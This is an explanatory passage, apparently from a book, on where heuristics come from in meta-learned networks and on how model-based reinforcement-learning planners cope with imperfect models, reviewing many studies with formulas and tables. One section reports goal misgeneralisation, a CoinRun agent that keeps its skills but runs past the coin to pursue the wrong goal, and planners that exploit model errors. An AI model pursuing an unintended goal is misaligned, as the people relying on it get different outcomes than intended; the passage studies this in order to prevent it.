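Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, used meta-learning to study where heuristics come from. In each trial, a network sees four numerical cues for each of two options, chooses one option and then learns which was better. An option's hidden score is

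y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + ε

where the x's are its cues, the w's are their weights and ε is noise. The weights stay the same for the ten trials of a task. For the next task, the researchers draw new weights from a normal distribution with mean zero, so a cue may count for or against an option. They set the noise so that a statistician who used all the evidence correctly would be right 85% of the time by the tenth trial.

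### A limit on description length

The network estimates the weights from the feedback so far and uses them to calculate the probability that each option is better. During meta-learning, Binz and colleagues minimised

Σ −log p(correct option) + β · KL[q(Θ) ‖ p(Θ)]

The sum penalises the network for giving a low probability to the better option. The other part is the network's description length, the amount of information needed to specify its parameters Θ. It compares the distribution of parameter values after training, q, with a prior, p, that favours zero. β sets the strength of the penalty on description length. At β = 0 there is no penalty for complexity, and at higher values the network keeps only its most useful connections.

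Binz and colleagues trained separate networks for three environments. In one, the cues always appeared in order of importance, but the network had to learn from feedback whether each counted for or against an option. In another, every cue counted in an option's favour, but their order didn't indicate their importance. In the third, the network could rely on neither order nor direction.

To see how the networks used the cues, the researchers measured the inequality of the weights with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For d weights, ignoring their signs, it is

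G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

Four equal weights give 0, a single non-zero weight among four gives 0.75, and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25.

| What is known about the cues | Network with a complexity limit | Best description of the human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Their order of importance | Uses the top cue alone | One cue, for 23 of 28 |
| Their directions | Weights all cues equally | Equal weights, for 24 of 24 |
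| Neither | Combines cues with different weights | The limited network's weighted combination, for 22 of 27 |

Networks without the limit tended to use the same heuristics in the first few trials, then moved to weighted combinations as feedback accumulated. Experience of a suitable environment therefore did not produce a lasting heuristic without the limit.

Each kind of knowledge probably lets the network use a simpler rule. If the most important cue always arrives at the same input, the network can drop its connections to the others and learn only which way that cue points. If every cue counts in favour, adding them up gives a reasonable prediction before any feedback. With neither kind of knowledge, any cue may be important and may point either way, so a network that ignores some inputs will fail on many tasks.

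The human results in the table come from students at the University of Marburg, who predicted the winners of a sports contest between aliens. The alien setting prevented them from using what they already knew about the cues. They chose correctly 68% of the time when they knew the order and 74% when they knew the directions. When they knew neither, many students given four cues performed at or near chance, so the result in the table comes from a version with two cues.

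These students could see every cue for free, which makes this an important addition to the evidence for one-reason choice. In most of the earlier evidence, people had to pay for cues or recall them from memory. But the single-cue rule here is simpler than take-the-best. With finely graded numbers, the top cue almost always separates the options, so the rule never uses a second cue.

The experiments do not show how an agent recognises which rule to use. Each network had trained in only one environment, and the researchers told the students about the order or the directions. The researchers suggest that a single network could receive a description of the environment at the start of a task, but they did not build one. The students did not improve from one task to the next, which fits the idea that they already had their strategies before the experiments. It is unknown whether those strategies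 came from evolution or from earlier experience.

### A default policy and a costly override

A limit on description length may also help explain why people and animals have both habits and plans. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, describe an agent with two networks. One learns a simple default policy, π₀. The other learns a control policy, π, which starts from the default and chooses the agent's actions. Training maximises

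E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where R is reward, L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, L(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe how the control policy departs from it, and λ is the price of information.

Suppose the default policy turns left at a junction 90% of the time. Turning left then takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and turning right takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. The agent should turn right only if the extra reward is worth the extra 3.2 bits. If further practice raises the default policy's rate of left turns to 99%, turning right takes 6.6 bits.

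When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent on the comparison task with ranked cues, it used one cue to choose, like the limited network. When they reduced the penalty for departing from the default policy, the agent's choices drew on several cues, while the default policy still used one. An agent can therefore contain a heuristic that does not show in its actions, which is one reason to look for heuristics in network circuits.

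The default policy can also ignore a cue that the agent needs. In a navigation task, a signal indicated which of two goals the agent should reach, and one goal came up more often. Both networks received the signal, but the default network learned to ignore it. After the researchers removed the control network, the agent went to the more frequent goal whatever the signal. Similarly, some people with damage to the front of the brain go to familiar places instead of the one they were asked to find.

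Moskovitz and colleagues rewarded their agent for pressing a lever, then gave the rewards whether or not it pressed. The longer it had earned rewards by pressing, the longer it kept pressing after the change, much like the overtrained rats. The agent's default policy gradually copies the rewarded action, which increases the penalty for any other action. Removing the default policy weakened the effect.

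Moskovitz and colleagues checked whether the model reproduced the broad patterns seen in the experiments, but did not fit it to individual choices. The agent uses one cue or several depending on how the penalties are set, so predicting what a given person will do requires an independent measure of those penalties.

### Training tasks written by a language model

The comparison tasks came from a formula, and a rule that works well on them may not work well in everyday life. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, tried to get more realistic tasks from a language model, Claude 2. They asked it to name related quantities, such as calorie intake and body weight, and to generate plausible values for them. They meta-trained networks on thousands of these tasks and called the result Ecologically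 Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI).

About 75% of the generated relations between two quantities were straight lines, and most of the lines rose. After training, ERMI learned rising lines better than falling ones, as people do. Its mean squared error was 0.53 for rising lines and 0.93 for falling ones. Jagadish and colleagues also tested ERMI on data from an experiment in which 177 people drew the curve they thought lay behind a set of scattered points. ERMI's error in predicting the drawings was 0.017 within the range of the points and 0.022 beyond it. A network trained on a mixture of functions chosen by researchers had errors of 0.026 and 0.042.

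The results for sorting objects into categories were less decisive. In one experiment, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 43% of people and an older statistical model was best for 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. For choices between two options, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 73% of people with two cues and 63% with four.

Those choices came only from the experiments in which people knew neither the order nor the directions of the cues. For the other conditions, Jagadish and colleagues examined the networks but did not fit them to human choices. The average Gini coefficients on the tenth trial were 0.34 with a known order, 0.07 with known directions and 0.18 with neither.

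Jagadish and colleagues interpret a coefficient of 0.34 as one-reason choice, but a network that used only one of the four cues would score 0.75, the maximum. Four weights drawn at random, as in the comparison tasks, have an average coefficient of about 0.31, so the network's weights were about as unequal as the true ones. The coefficient of 0.07 is much better evidence for equal weighting than 0.34 is for one-reason choice. ERMI has no limit on description length, so its weak preference for a single cue agrees with what Binz and colleagues found when they removed their own limit.

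It is also unclear what environment the generated tasks represent. Jagadish and colleagues checked some of the tasks' statistics against 60 real regression and 28 real classification datasets. But the language model that generated the tasks learned from what people write, and people may write more often about quantities that rise together because such relations are easier to notice. The tasks may then already contain the human habits that ERMI is supposed to explain. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that the data may reflect human limits.

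### Chasing a target whose path is known

An agent can also appear to follow a simple rule when it has a perfect model and no limit on complexity. In Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, an agent has to reach a moving target at time T. It has all the information that determines the target's path, and it chooses its whole sequence of movements at the start. In one dimension, and without discounting of later rewards, it maximises

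−∫₀ᵀ [ (α/2)u² + (1/2β)(x − f)² ] dt − (g/2)(x_T − f_T)²

Here u is the agent's speed, x its position and f the target's position. The constant α sets the penalty for effort, and g sets the penalty for ending away from the target. The middle term penalizes distance from the target during the pursuit, more heavily as β gets smaller. This β is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty for complexity.

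If there is no proximity cost, the best policy is to move at a constant speed towards the place where the target will be:

u = [g / (α/T + g)] · f_T / T

Suppose α/T = 1, g = 9, and the target will be 10 m away after five seconds. The agent should move at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 m/s and finish at 9 m, because covering the last metre would take more effort than it is worth. As the proximity cost rises, the best path bends towards the target's current position and then stays close to it.

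That path looks like chasing, but uncertainty doesn't cause it, because the agent knows where the target is going. An animal that chases its prey may therefore be able to predict the prey's path and still have a reason to stay close. Similarly, we can't tell from a fielder's path whether he has a model of the ball's flight.

Vastola and Rajan also worked out how an agent learns this task by trial and error. With only effort and endpoint costs, the endpoint error shrinks at a rate proportional to α/T + g, and all other errors at a rate proportional to α/T. With the numbers above, the endpoint error shrinks ten times as fast as the others, so when it has fallen by 99%, they have fallen by only 37%. The agent therefore learns to reach the target long before it learns an efficient path. Simulations with the other costs gave a similar result.

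In the model, the agent's observations have no noise, and the agent does not look at the target again after it starts, so even the path that resembles chasing is planned in advance. The model can therefore explain why an agent with good predictions might stay close to its target, but it cannot show how well a reactive policy performs when predictions are poor.

### A robot that keeps little information

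Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, limited the information a policy uses. One network turns the robot's observations into a few internal variables, and another turns those variables into actions. Training minimises

β E[cost] + Σₜ I(xₜ; x̃ₜ)

where xₜ is the full state at time t and x̃ₜ stands for the internal variables. I is mutual information, which measures how much the internal variables reveal about the state. A smaller β gives more importance to discarding information.

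In a simple simulation, a robot starts somewhere on a 5 m track with a wall at one end and lava at the other. It has five steps to stop at a goal 3 m from the wall. A policy trained in the standard way, only to minimise cost, used the position sensor to drive the robot straight to the goal. The limited policy drove the robot into the wall from any starting point, then back to the goal. Touching the wall put the robot in a known position, so it hardly needed the sensor. With an accurate sensor, the average cost was 31 for the standard policy and 36 for the limited one. When Pacelli and Majumdar made the sensor's typical error 1 m, the standard policy's average cost rose to 172 and the limited policy's to 37.

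In a second simulation, inspired by how people catch balls, a robot moved along a line to meet a ball it saw through a camera. It trained in front of a red brick wall. Pacelli and Majumdar then added noise to the pictures or replaced the wall with one of seven others. The table gives the average distance between the robot and the ball when the ball landed.

| Setting | Standard policy | Limited policy |
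|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.09 m | 0.18 m |
| Strongest image noise | 1.87 m | 0.27 m |
| New wall 1 | 1.83 m | 1.23 m |
| New wall 2 | 2.14 m | 0.80 m |
| New wall 3 | 1.39 m | 0.26 m |
| New wall 4 | 0.95 m | 0.28 m |
| New wall 5 | 0.82 m | 0.37 m |
| New wall 6 | 2.08 m | about 1.66 m |
| New wall 7 (reddish) | 0.09 m | 0.15 m |

Pacelli and Majumdar give a distance of 0.166 m for the limited policy in front of wall 6, but this is probably an error, because the cost they report implies a distance ten times as large.

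The limited policy did worse than the standard policy in training and with the wall most like the original, but better with every other wall. The ball always landed 0.5 m from the centre of the robot's starting range, which ran from −2 m to 2 m, so a robot that never moved would have missed by about 1.06 m on average. The standard policy's average miss was larger than that with four of the new walls, and the limited policy's with two.

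Because the ball followed the same flight every time, the robot could have learned to drive to the usual landing point without watching the ball. Pacelli and Majumdar did not test whether the policy followed anything like the fielder's rule. Varying the throw would be a good way to find out. Their results do show that a policy using less information can be less sensitive to an irrelevant change.

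A third simulation, in which a robot arm had to pick up a mug, shows the limit of this protection. When the researchers turned the mug to new angles, failures rose from 10.7% to 18.2% for the standard policy and from 9.4% to 13.2% for the limited one. When they moved the mug outside its usual area, the two policies failed about equally often, at 36.7% and 35.8%. The mug's exact angle matters little for grasping it, but the arm needs to know where the mug is.

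### Shortcuts and the coin

Training that favours simple policies may favour a cue the designer never meant the agent to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world.

Zech and colleagues (2018) found an example in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, about 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. The networks could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly, so the hospital was a useful cue to the diagnosis. A network ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but 82% of the time on images from a third.

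Agents can make the same kind of mistake about a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It happened less often when the coin was placed randomly in some of the training levels.

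Rare exceptions may still give the agent little reason to learn the right goal. Suppose the coin is out of place in one in 50 training levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those. The agent then fails in only 1% of training levels. If the coin is always out of place after deployment, the same policy fails half the time.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed training agents for the lowest worst-case regret instead of the highest average reward. Regret is the best reward an agent could have earned minus the reward it did earn. If a coin is worth 1, running past a reachable coin gives a regret of 1, however rare such levels are. They proved that an agent with close to the highest average reward can pursue the wrong goal, while one with close to the lowest possible worst-case regret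 cannot. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, but did not always find the right policy. The approach also needs levels in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, running right never causes regret.

### Why ecological rationality predicts both results

"Run right" is an excellent rule by the standard of ecological rationality when the coin is always on the right. It is also simpler than looking for the coin, much as using one cue is simpler than weighing four. The agent has made no error about the levels it trained on. When the researchers move the coin, the cue becomes less valid, but the policy stays the same.

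More training of the same kind cannot correct this. If the coin is at the end of every training level, running right and going to the coin earn the same reward, whether the agent sees ten levels or 100,000. Which rule it learns then depends on something else, such as how easily the network can represent each one. A level where the coin is not at the end gives the agent evidence about which of the two earns the reward.

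The theory also suggests which rules will keep working when conditions change. The fielder's rule still works with air resistance because it depends on geometry, but nothing in CoinRun requires the coin to be on the right. Before deploying an agent, an engineer can therefore ask what made each cue reliable in training and test the agent where that no longer holds.

The networks trained on ranked cues would be good subjects for such a test. Binz and colleagues evaluated each network in the kind of environment it had trained for. If the cues were shuffled so that the most important one arrived at a different input, a network that lacked the necessary connections would have to be retrained to use it, because feedback after training changes the network's activity but not its parameters.

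## Reinforcement-learning agents that plan with imperfect models

A network that relies on a single cue fails when that cue no longer predicts the right answer. An agent that plans with a learned model also tends to choose plans for which the model's predictions are wrong, because it searches for the plan that the model rates best.

### How a planner exploits model errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 0, using a model whose predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and that prediction will average about 2.5. With 10 plans it would average about 1.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. The model is right on average across all the plans, but it overestimates the one the planner picks, and comparing more plans increases the overestimate. This is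 planner overfitting again, which reinforcement-learning researchers also call model exploitation.

Planning with an imperfect model may still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an average predicted value of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8, well above that of a plan picked at random. If the errors are three times as large, the average predicted value rises to 7.9 and the average true value falls to 0.8. Errors also tend to be largest where the agent has the least data. If a model is accurate about 50 familiar plans and very inaccurate about 50 unfamiliar ones, the plan with the highest predicted value will usually be an unfamiliar one.

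An agent that plans before each action can discover an optimistic error soon after acting on it, but one that trains inside its model may not. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, the agent learns from simulated experience as if it were real, so it can spend thousands of attempts practising a manoeuvre that works only in the model. Pessimistic errors are harder to discover, because a planner that underrates a good path has no reason to take it.

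### Short simulated runs

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) reduce this risk by keeping simulated runs short. Their agent acts in the real environment and records the states it visits. It then picks recorded states at random, simulates a few steps from each with its learned model, and trains its policy on the results. In a 1,000-step episode, a simulation from the start would need 900 predictions in a row to reach step 900. The agent can instead start from a state it recorded at step 900, which lets it practise the late parts of a task without a long chain of predictions.

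In the group's worst-case analysis, the best choice was not to use the model at all, but the analysis relied on a pessimistic assumption about how quickly the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the data. The researchers measured this growth and found it slow enough to make a few simulated steps worthwhile. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a strong model-free method did after 3 million. They still had to choose the length of the simulated runs for each task, and they used that length in every state, even where the model was poor.

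### A different horizon in each state

In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns where its model is accurate. It doesn't simulate anything when it acts, but in training it uses the model to improve its estimates of each state's value. To make an estimate, it can simulate h steps from the state, add up the predicted rewards, and add its current estimate for the last state it reaches. With h = 0, it does not use the model. As h increases, the result depends more on the model and less on the agent's current estimates, which are poor early in training.

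After each real step, the agent measures W(s, a), the distance between the state that the model predicted and the state that followed. It learns how this error accumulates over h steps from

E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γ E(s′, a′, h − 1)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is zero when h = 0. Model-free agents use the same kind of update to learn about future rewards, and here model error takes the place of reward. The agent then averages its value estimates for all horizons up to a maximum, giving each horizon a weight proportional to exp(−E/τ). With τ = 0.01, a horizon with an accumulated error of 0.01 gets 37% as much weight as one with no error. A horizon with an accumulated error of 0.05 gets less than 1% as much.

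One test used a maze of four rooms, each with 9 × 9 cells, and planning agents could simulate at most five steps ahead. The model was exact in three rooms, but in the fourth it predicted a random position in the maze after every action. Learning broke down in an agent that always simulated five steps. The adaptive agent learned to ignore the model in the fourth room and learned the task faster than a model-free agent.

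That test used a fixed model. When the agent had to learn its model at the same time, the adaptive horizon brought no improvement, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of tracking the errors of a changing model. They then trained the model on only the half of each data batch with the smallest estimated errors, so that it could specialize in what was easy to predict and the agent could learn not to use it elsewhere. Together with the adaptive horizon, this training outperformed all the methods they compared it with. An agent may therefore benefit more from a model that is accurate only in some situations, provided the agent can tell which ones, than from a model trained to cover everything.

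### Changing only the horizon

An experiment in *HaM-World* (2026) tests more directly what happens when an agent plans too far ahead. The agent controls simulated robots using a form of model predictive control. Before each action, it samples sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and samples again near the best ones, for six rounds. It normally plans six steps ahead. The experiment used trained agents and changed only how many steps ahead they planned.

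| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching for a target | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead took more than three times as long as planning 6, and it lowered the return on three of the four tasks. The model's prediction error was about 8 to 16 times as large after 20 steps as after 3, so the results fit the trade-off in the horizon bound.

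Model error may not be the only cause. The planner used the same number of samples at every horizon, and a good sequence of 20 actions is harder to find by sampling than a good sequence of six. The agents had also trained with a six-step planner. Running the same search with an exact simulator instead of the model would show how much of the loss comes from the model. The size of the prediction error also does not explain why the return fell by 86% in the finger task but by only 16% in the reaching task, where the error at 20 steps was larger.

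A six-step planner can cope with episodes of hundreds of steps because it accounts for later rewards by adding a learned estimate of the value of the last state in each sequence.

### Too little data or too simple a model

An agent needs to know where its model is accurate in order to plan only there. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a learned model can be wrong. The agent may have too little data, so that many settings of the model's parameters fit what it has seen, in which case more data will help. Or the model may be too simple to represent the environment, and it will stay wrong however much data the agent collects.

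A common way to detect errors is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. When data are scarce, the networks usually disagree. But when they are all too simple in the same way, more data can lead them to agree on the same wrong answer. Abbas and colleagues therefore have a single network predict both an outcome μ and a variance σ². If the true outcome is y, training minimises

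(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives σ² = (y − μ)². The network therefore does best by predicting its expected squared error, whether that error comes from randomness in the environment or from the network being too simple.

The test used Acrobot, a simulation loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar. The model was a network with 128, 64, 16 or 4 units in its hidden layer. An agent that always trusted the model could learn faster than a model-free agent when the model was one of the two larger networks, but it did very badly with the two smaller ones. An agent that gave less weight to simulated runs with a high predicted variance learned faster than the model-free agent with all four networks.

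With disagreement between networks in place of the learned variance, the agent with the four-unit models did about as well at first. Later in training its performance collapsed, presumably because more data of the same kind had led the networks to agree on wrong predictions, so their disagreement no longer signaled the errors.

The learned variance can also miss large errors in situations the network has never seen, because training doesn't teach the network to predict them there. Disagreement between networks is more informative in those situations. Abbas and colleagues found that a combination of the two tracked the model's true error in Acrobot better than either did alone, throughout training.

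### Steering around known errors

A robot can also find errors by comparing each prediction with what happens. Correcting the model is often harder, because engineers may have spent hours computing it in advance, or because the robot cannot tell which part of it is wrong. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces CMAX, an algorithm that leaves the model as it is and makes the planner avoid actions whose outcomes the model is known to get wrong.

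The robot plans a route and carries out the first action. If the result differs from the prediction, the robot records that action in that state as incorrect and raises its cost to |S|, the number of states. Ordinary actions cost at most 1, so the new cost is at least as high as that of an ordinary path through every state, and the planner will try other routes first. The robot can then replan without correcting its model of what the action does.

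Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal within |S|² steps, where |S| is the number of states, if three conditions hold. Actions must have predictable results, the robot's initial estimates must not overestimate the remaining cost, and there must always be a route to the goal that avoids every transition the robot has found incorrect. If the robot can search the whole state space before each action, the limit falls to |S|(|X| + 1), where |X| is the number of incorrect transitions. With 100 states and three incorrect transitions, the limit is 400 steps instead of 10,000.

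In a simulated test, a gripper had to push a box past obstacles that were missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 85% for a planner that knew about the obstacles. The better of two methods that tried to correct the model succeeded in 50%, and Q-learning, a model-free method, succeeded in 45%. In another test, a real robot arm had to move a heavy dumbbell that its model represented as light. The arm could not lift the dumbbell over an obstacle, so it recorded those movements as incorrectly modeled and carried the dumbbell around the back. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light block.

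CMAX is less useful when most of the model is wrong. Vemula and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid of 100 × 100 cells, some of them covered in ice that the model did not include. On ice, the robot slid two cells sideways instead of one. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal.

| Icy cells | CMAX | Planner that corrects its model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
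| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

With ice on 40% of the cells, using the wrong model was still much better than using none. The planner that corrected its model did slightly better than CMAX here, since an error this simple is easy to learn. With ice on 80% of the cells, the robot did best by learning from experience.

### When every route crosses an error

Sometimes a robot cannot avoid the part of the world that its model gets wrong. If it has to move a heavy object to a higher table, every route includes lifting, and CMAX will keep raising the cost of lifting. *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) lets the robot use transitions that the model gets wrong. For each one, the robot stores the cost of the action plus the estimated remaining cost from the state it actually reached. The planner simulates where the model seems correct. When its search reaches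 an incorrect transition, it uses the stored value and simulates no further along that branch.

In one experiment, CMAX and CMAX++ each controlled a simulated robot driving round a track with five icy patches. CMAX could leave the robot stuck on the ice once it had penalised every way out. The robot completed 200 laps in two of ten trials with CMAX and in all ten with CMAX++. CMAX found shorter routes in the early laps, because CMAX++ needs experience before its stored values are accurate. An adaptive version that favours CMAX at first and CMAX++ later also finished every trial and was faster than both.

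The guarantee for CMAX++ requires the model to be optimistic, meaning that it never overestimates the true cost of reaching the goal. Optimistic errors cause trouble in simulated training, but a robot that acts on one in the real environment soon discovers it, whereas a pessimistic error can keep the robot away from a good route forever. Model exploitation therefore helps an agent find mistakes when it can test its plans in the real environment and recover from failure, as the robot on the ice can, though a walker who steps onto a rotten bridge may not.

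LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2020) take another approach in *Learning skills to patch plans based on inaccurate models*. Their robot follows a planner until it detects a model error, then switches to a learned, model-free policy to complete the task. As Vemula and colleagues point out, this policy has to learn from an expert's demonstrations, while CMAX++ uses only the robot's own experience. The demonstrations take human effort, but they let the robot avoid some of the failures it would otherwise have to learn from.

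### Learning when to plan

In all of these methods, engineers write the rule for how far to trust the model. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) instead trains a network, called the meta-policy, to choose between one action from a reactive policy and a short, medium or long plan. The network is trained to reach a goal in as little time as possible, including the time spent planning.

The reactive policy combines four networks trained to copy a planner on half of the layouts in each task. It performs well on those layouts but often poorly on the rest. At each decision, the meta-policy receives an uncertainty score for the reactive policy, the distance to the goal and its previous choice, along with the same information from the previous three decisions. In tasks with continuous movement, the uncertainty score measures how much the four networks disagree. In tasks with separate actions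 such as "left" and "right", it measures how evenly their averaged probabilities are spread over the actions. Labiosa and Hanna leave the state itself out of these inputs because a meta-policy that used it could fail on unfamiliar layouts, as the reactive policy does.

Every action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps takes another 0.5k. Ten reactive steps therefore take 10 units, while planning and carrying out ten steps takes 15. The agent carries out every step of a plan before deciding again. The table gives the average time taken on five tasks, with the best fixed strategy chosen separately for each task.

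| Task | Meta-policy | Best fixed strategy | Always reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes onto targets | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 |
| Navigating with continuous movements | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 |

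The meta-policy did best on every task, although the gain was small for the door task and continuous navigation. Without the uncertainty score, the average cost over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8. Without the earlier observations, it rose to 43.5, perhaps because the meta-policy could no longer detect whether the reactive policy was making progress. Removing the distance to the goal made little difference on average and helped with pushing boxes.

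The planner in Labiosa and Hanna's experiments has a perfect model of the environment, so they tested how an agent can cope with an unreliable reactive policy, not an unreliable model. The meta-policy does not measure the planner's accuracy, which was unnecessary here because a long enough plan was almost always good. If the model were wrong on unfamiliar layouts, a high uncertainty score could make the agent switch from a poor policy to a poor plan. In theories of arbitration in the brain, the brain compares the uncertainty of both systems, and an artificial agent with a learned model would probably have to do the same.

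In the test that came closest to an unreliable model, the agent's movements sometimes went wrong at random. With a low level of noise, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The reactive policy observes the state before every action, so it can respond to a wrong movement, whereas an agent carrying out a long plan without observing the state cannot. But more frequent observation would not help as much with a systematic error, such as a wall missing from the model.

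Disagreement between networks also has the weakness that Abbas and colleagues found. If all four copies of the reactive policy make the same mistake, the uncertainty score will be low and the meta-policy is likely to allow the mistake. This did not seem to cause much trouble on these tasks, but it could with networks too small to represent the right policy.

In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. As it improved, its uncertainty fell, and the meta-policy gradually stopped using the planner. Acting without planning saves time as long as the environment stays the same. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the meta-policy would return to planning if the reactive policy got worse.

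### Models that only have to rank actions

A planner can badly misjudge the values of its actions and still choose well if it ranks them correctly. *HaM-World* tested ranking directly. In 600 situations, its model and an established one, TD-MPC2, scored the same 64 action sequences, and every sequence was then run in the simulator. HaM-World gave its highest score to the best sequence in 33% of the situations and TD-MPC2 in 15%, compared with 1.6% for a random choice. HaM-World still usually missed the best sequence, but its mistakes lost less return, and agents that acted on its choices got an average return of 123, against 97 with TD-MPC2.

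Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is value-equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it leads to the same value updates. When the rewards are correct, this requires

Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

on average over the actions that each policy takes, where p is the true probability of reaching state s′, p̂ is the model's probability and v is any value function in the set. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, worth 10, or state B, worth 0. A model that always predicts state C, worth 5, is wrong every time, but both sides of the equation equal 5.

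In this example, if the agent's goal changes so that C is worth nothing, the model will value the action at 0, although its true value is still 5. A model that is value-equivalent for one goal can therefore be useless for another. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, under which only agents that can achieve a wide range of goals must have accurate transition probabilities.

The best-known agent with a model of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. MuZero turns what it observes into an internal state, predicts how each action would change that state, and searches through possible sequences of actions. During training, it runs the model forward for a few steps and adjusts it to predict the reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would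 choose. This training does not require the internal state to represent the pieces on the board. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, which planned with the exact rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents and used the learned models to predict the value of different policies. The predictions became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had produced the training data, so the models were of little use for evaluating unfamiliar policies. This limits how much MuZero can improve by planning, because planning helps most when it finds actions the agent would not already take.

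MuZero is partly protected from its model's errors because its search mostly explores actions to which its learned policy already gives high probability, and these are the actions most common in the model's training data. The reactive policy therefore keeps the planner close to the part of the world that the model predicts well. A short planning horizon gives similar protection, but MuZero's search may miss the best plan if that plan is unusual.

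### Simple predictions of teammates

Other agents are often the hardest part of the environment to predict. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never practised with. It has little data about them, and they may change their behaviour. *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2023) gives the planner a simple model of its teammates that draws on research into ecological rationality.

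Their agents predict what others will do with fast-and-frugal trees. Such a tree consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a prediction. To predict whether a guard will shoot, an agent might first check whether an attacker is in range. If not, it predicts that the guard will not shoot. If so, it checks whether the guard is facing the attacker, and predicts a shot only if the answer is yes. As with take-the-best, the agent often reaches a prediction without using all the cues.

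The agent can learn these trees from a few examples and revise them when a teammate stops behaving as they predict. It uses the predictions to plan its own actions. Dodampegama and Sridharan tested the agents in simulated football and in a game in which guards defend a fort. The agents performed about as well as or better than agents that had learned from much more data. They also reasoned from hand-written rules about each game, so the comparison does not show how much of their success came from the trees.

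## What is found inside trained networks

A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, or only to earn rewards, has no part designed as a world model, unlike a planner whose engineers built one in. The network may have learned a world model, a collection of simple rules, or both, and researchers have to examine its internal activity to find out.

### Probing and intervention

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple, usually linear, function that researchers fit to recover some fact about the world from these numbers. Li and colleagues cite a network that other researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it indicated very accurately whether a review was positive or negative.

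A successful probe can still mislead if the fact was just as easy to read from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other are enough to estimate roughly where places are, so finding geography in a language model's activations may reveal little about what the network has computed. A probe may also find information that has no effect on the network's output.

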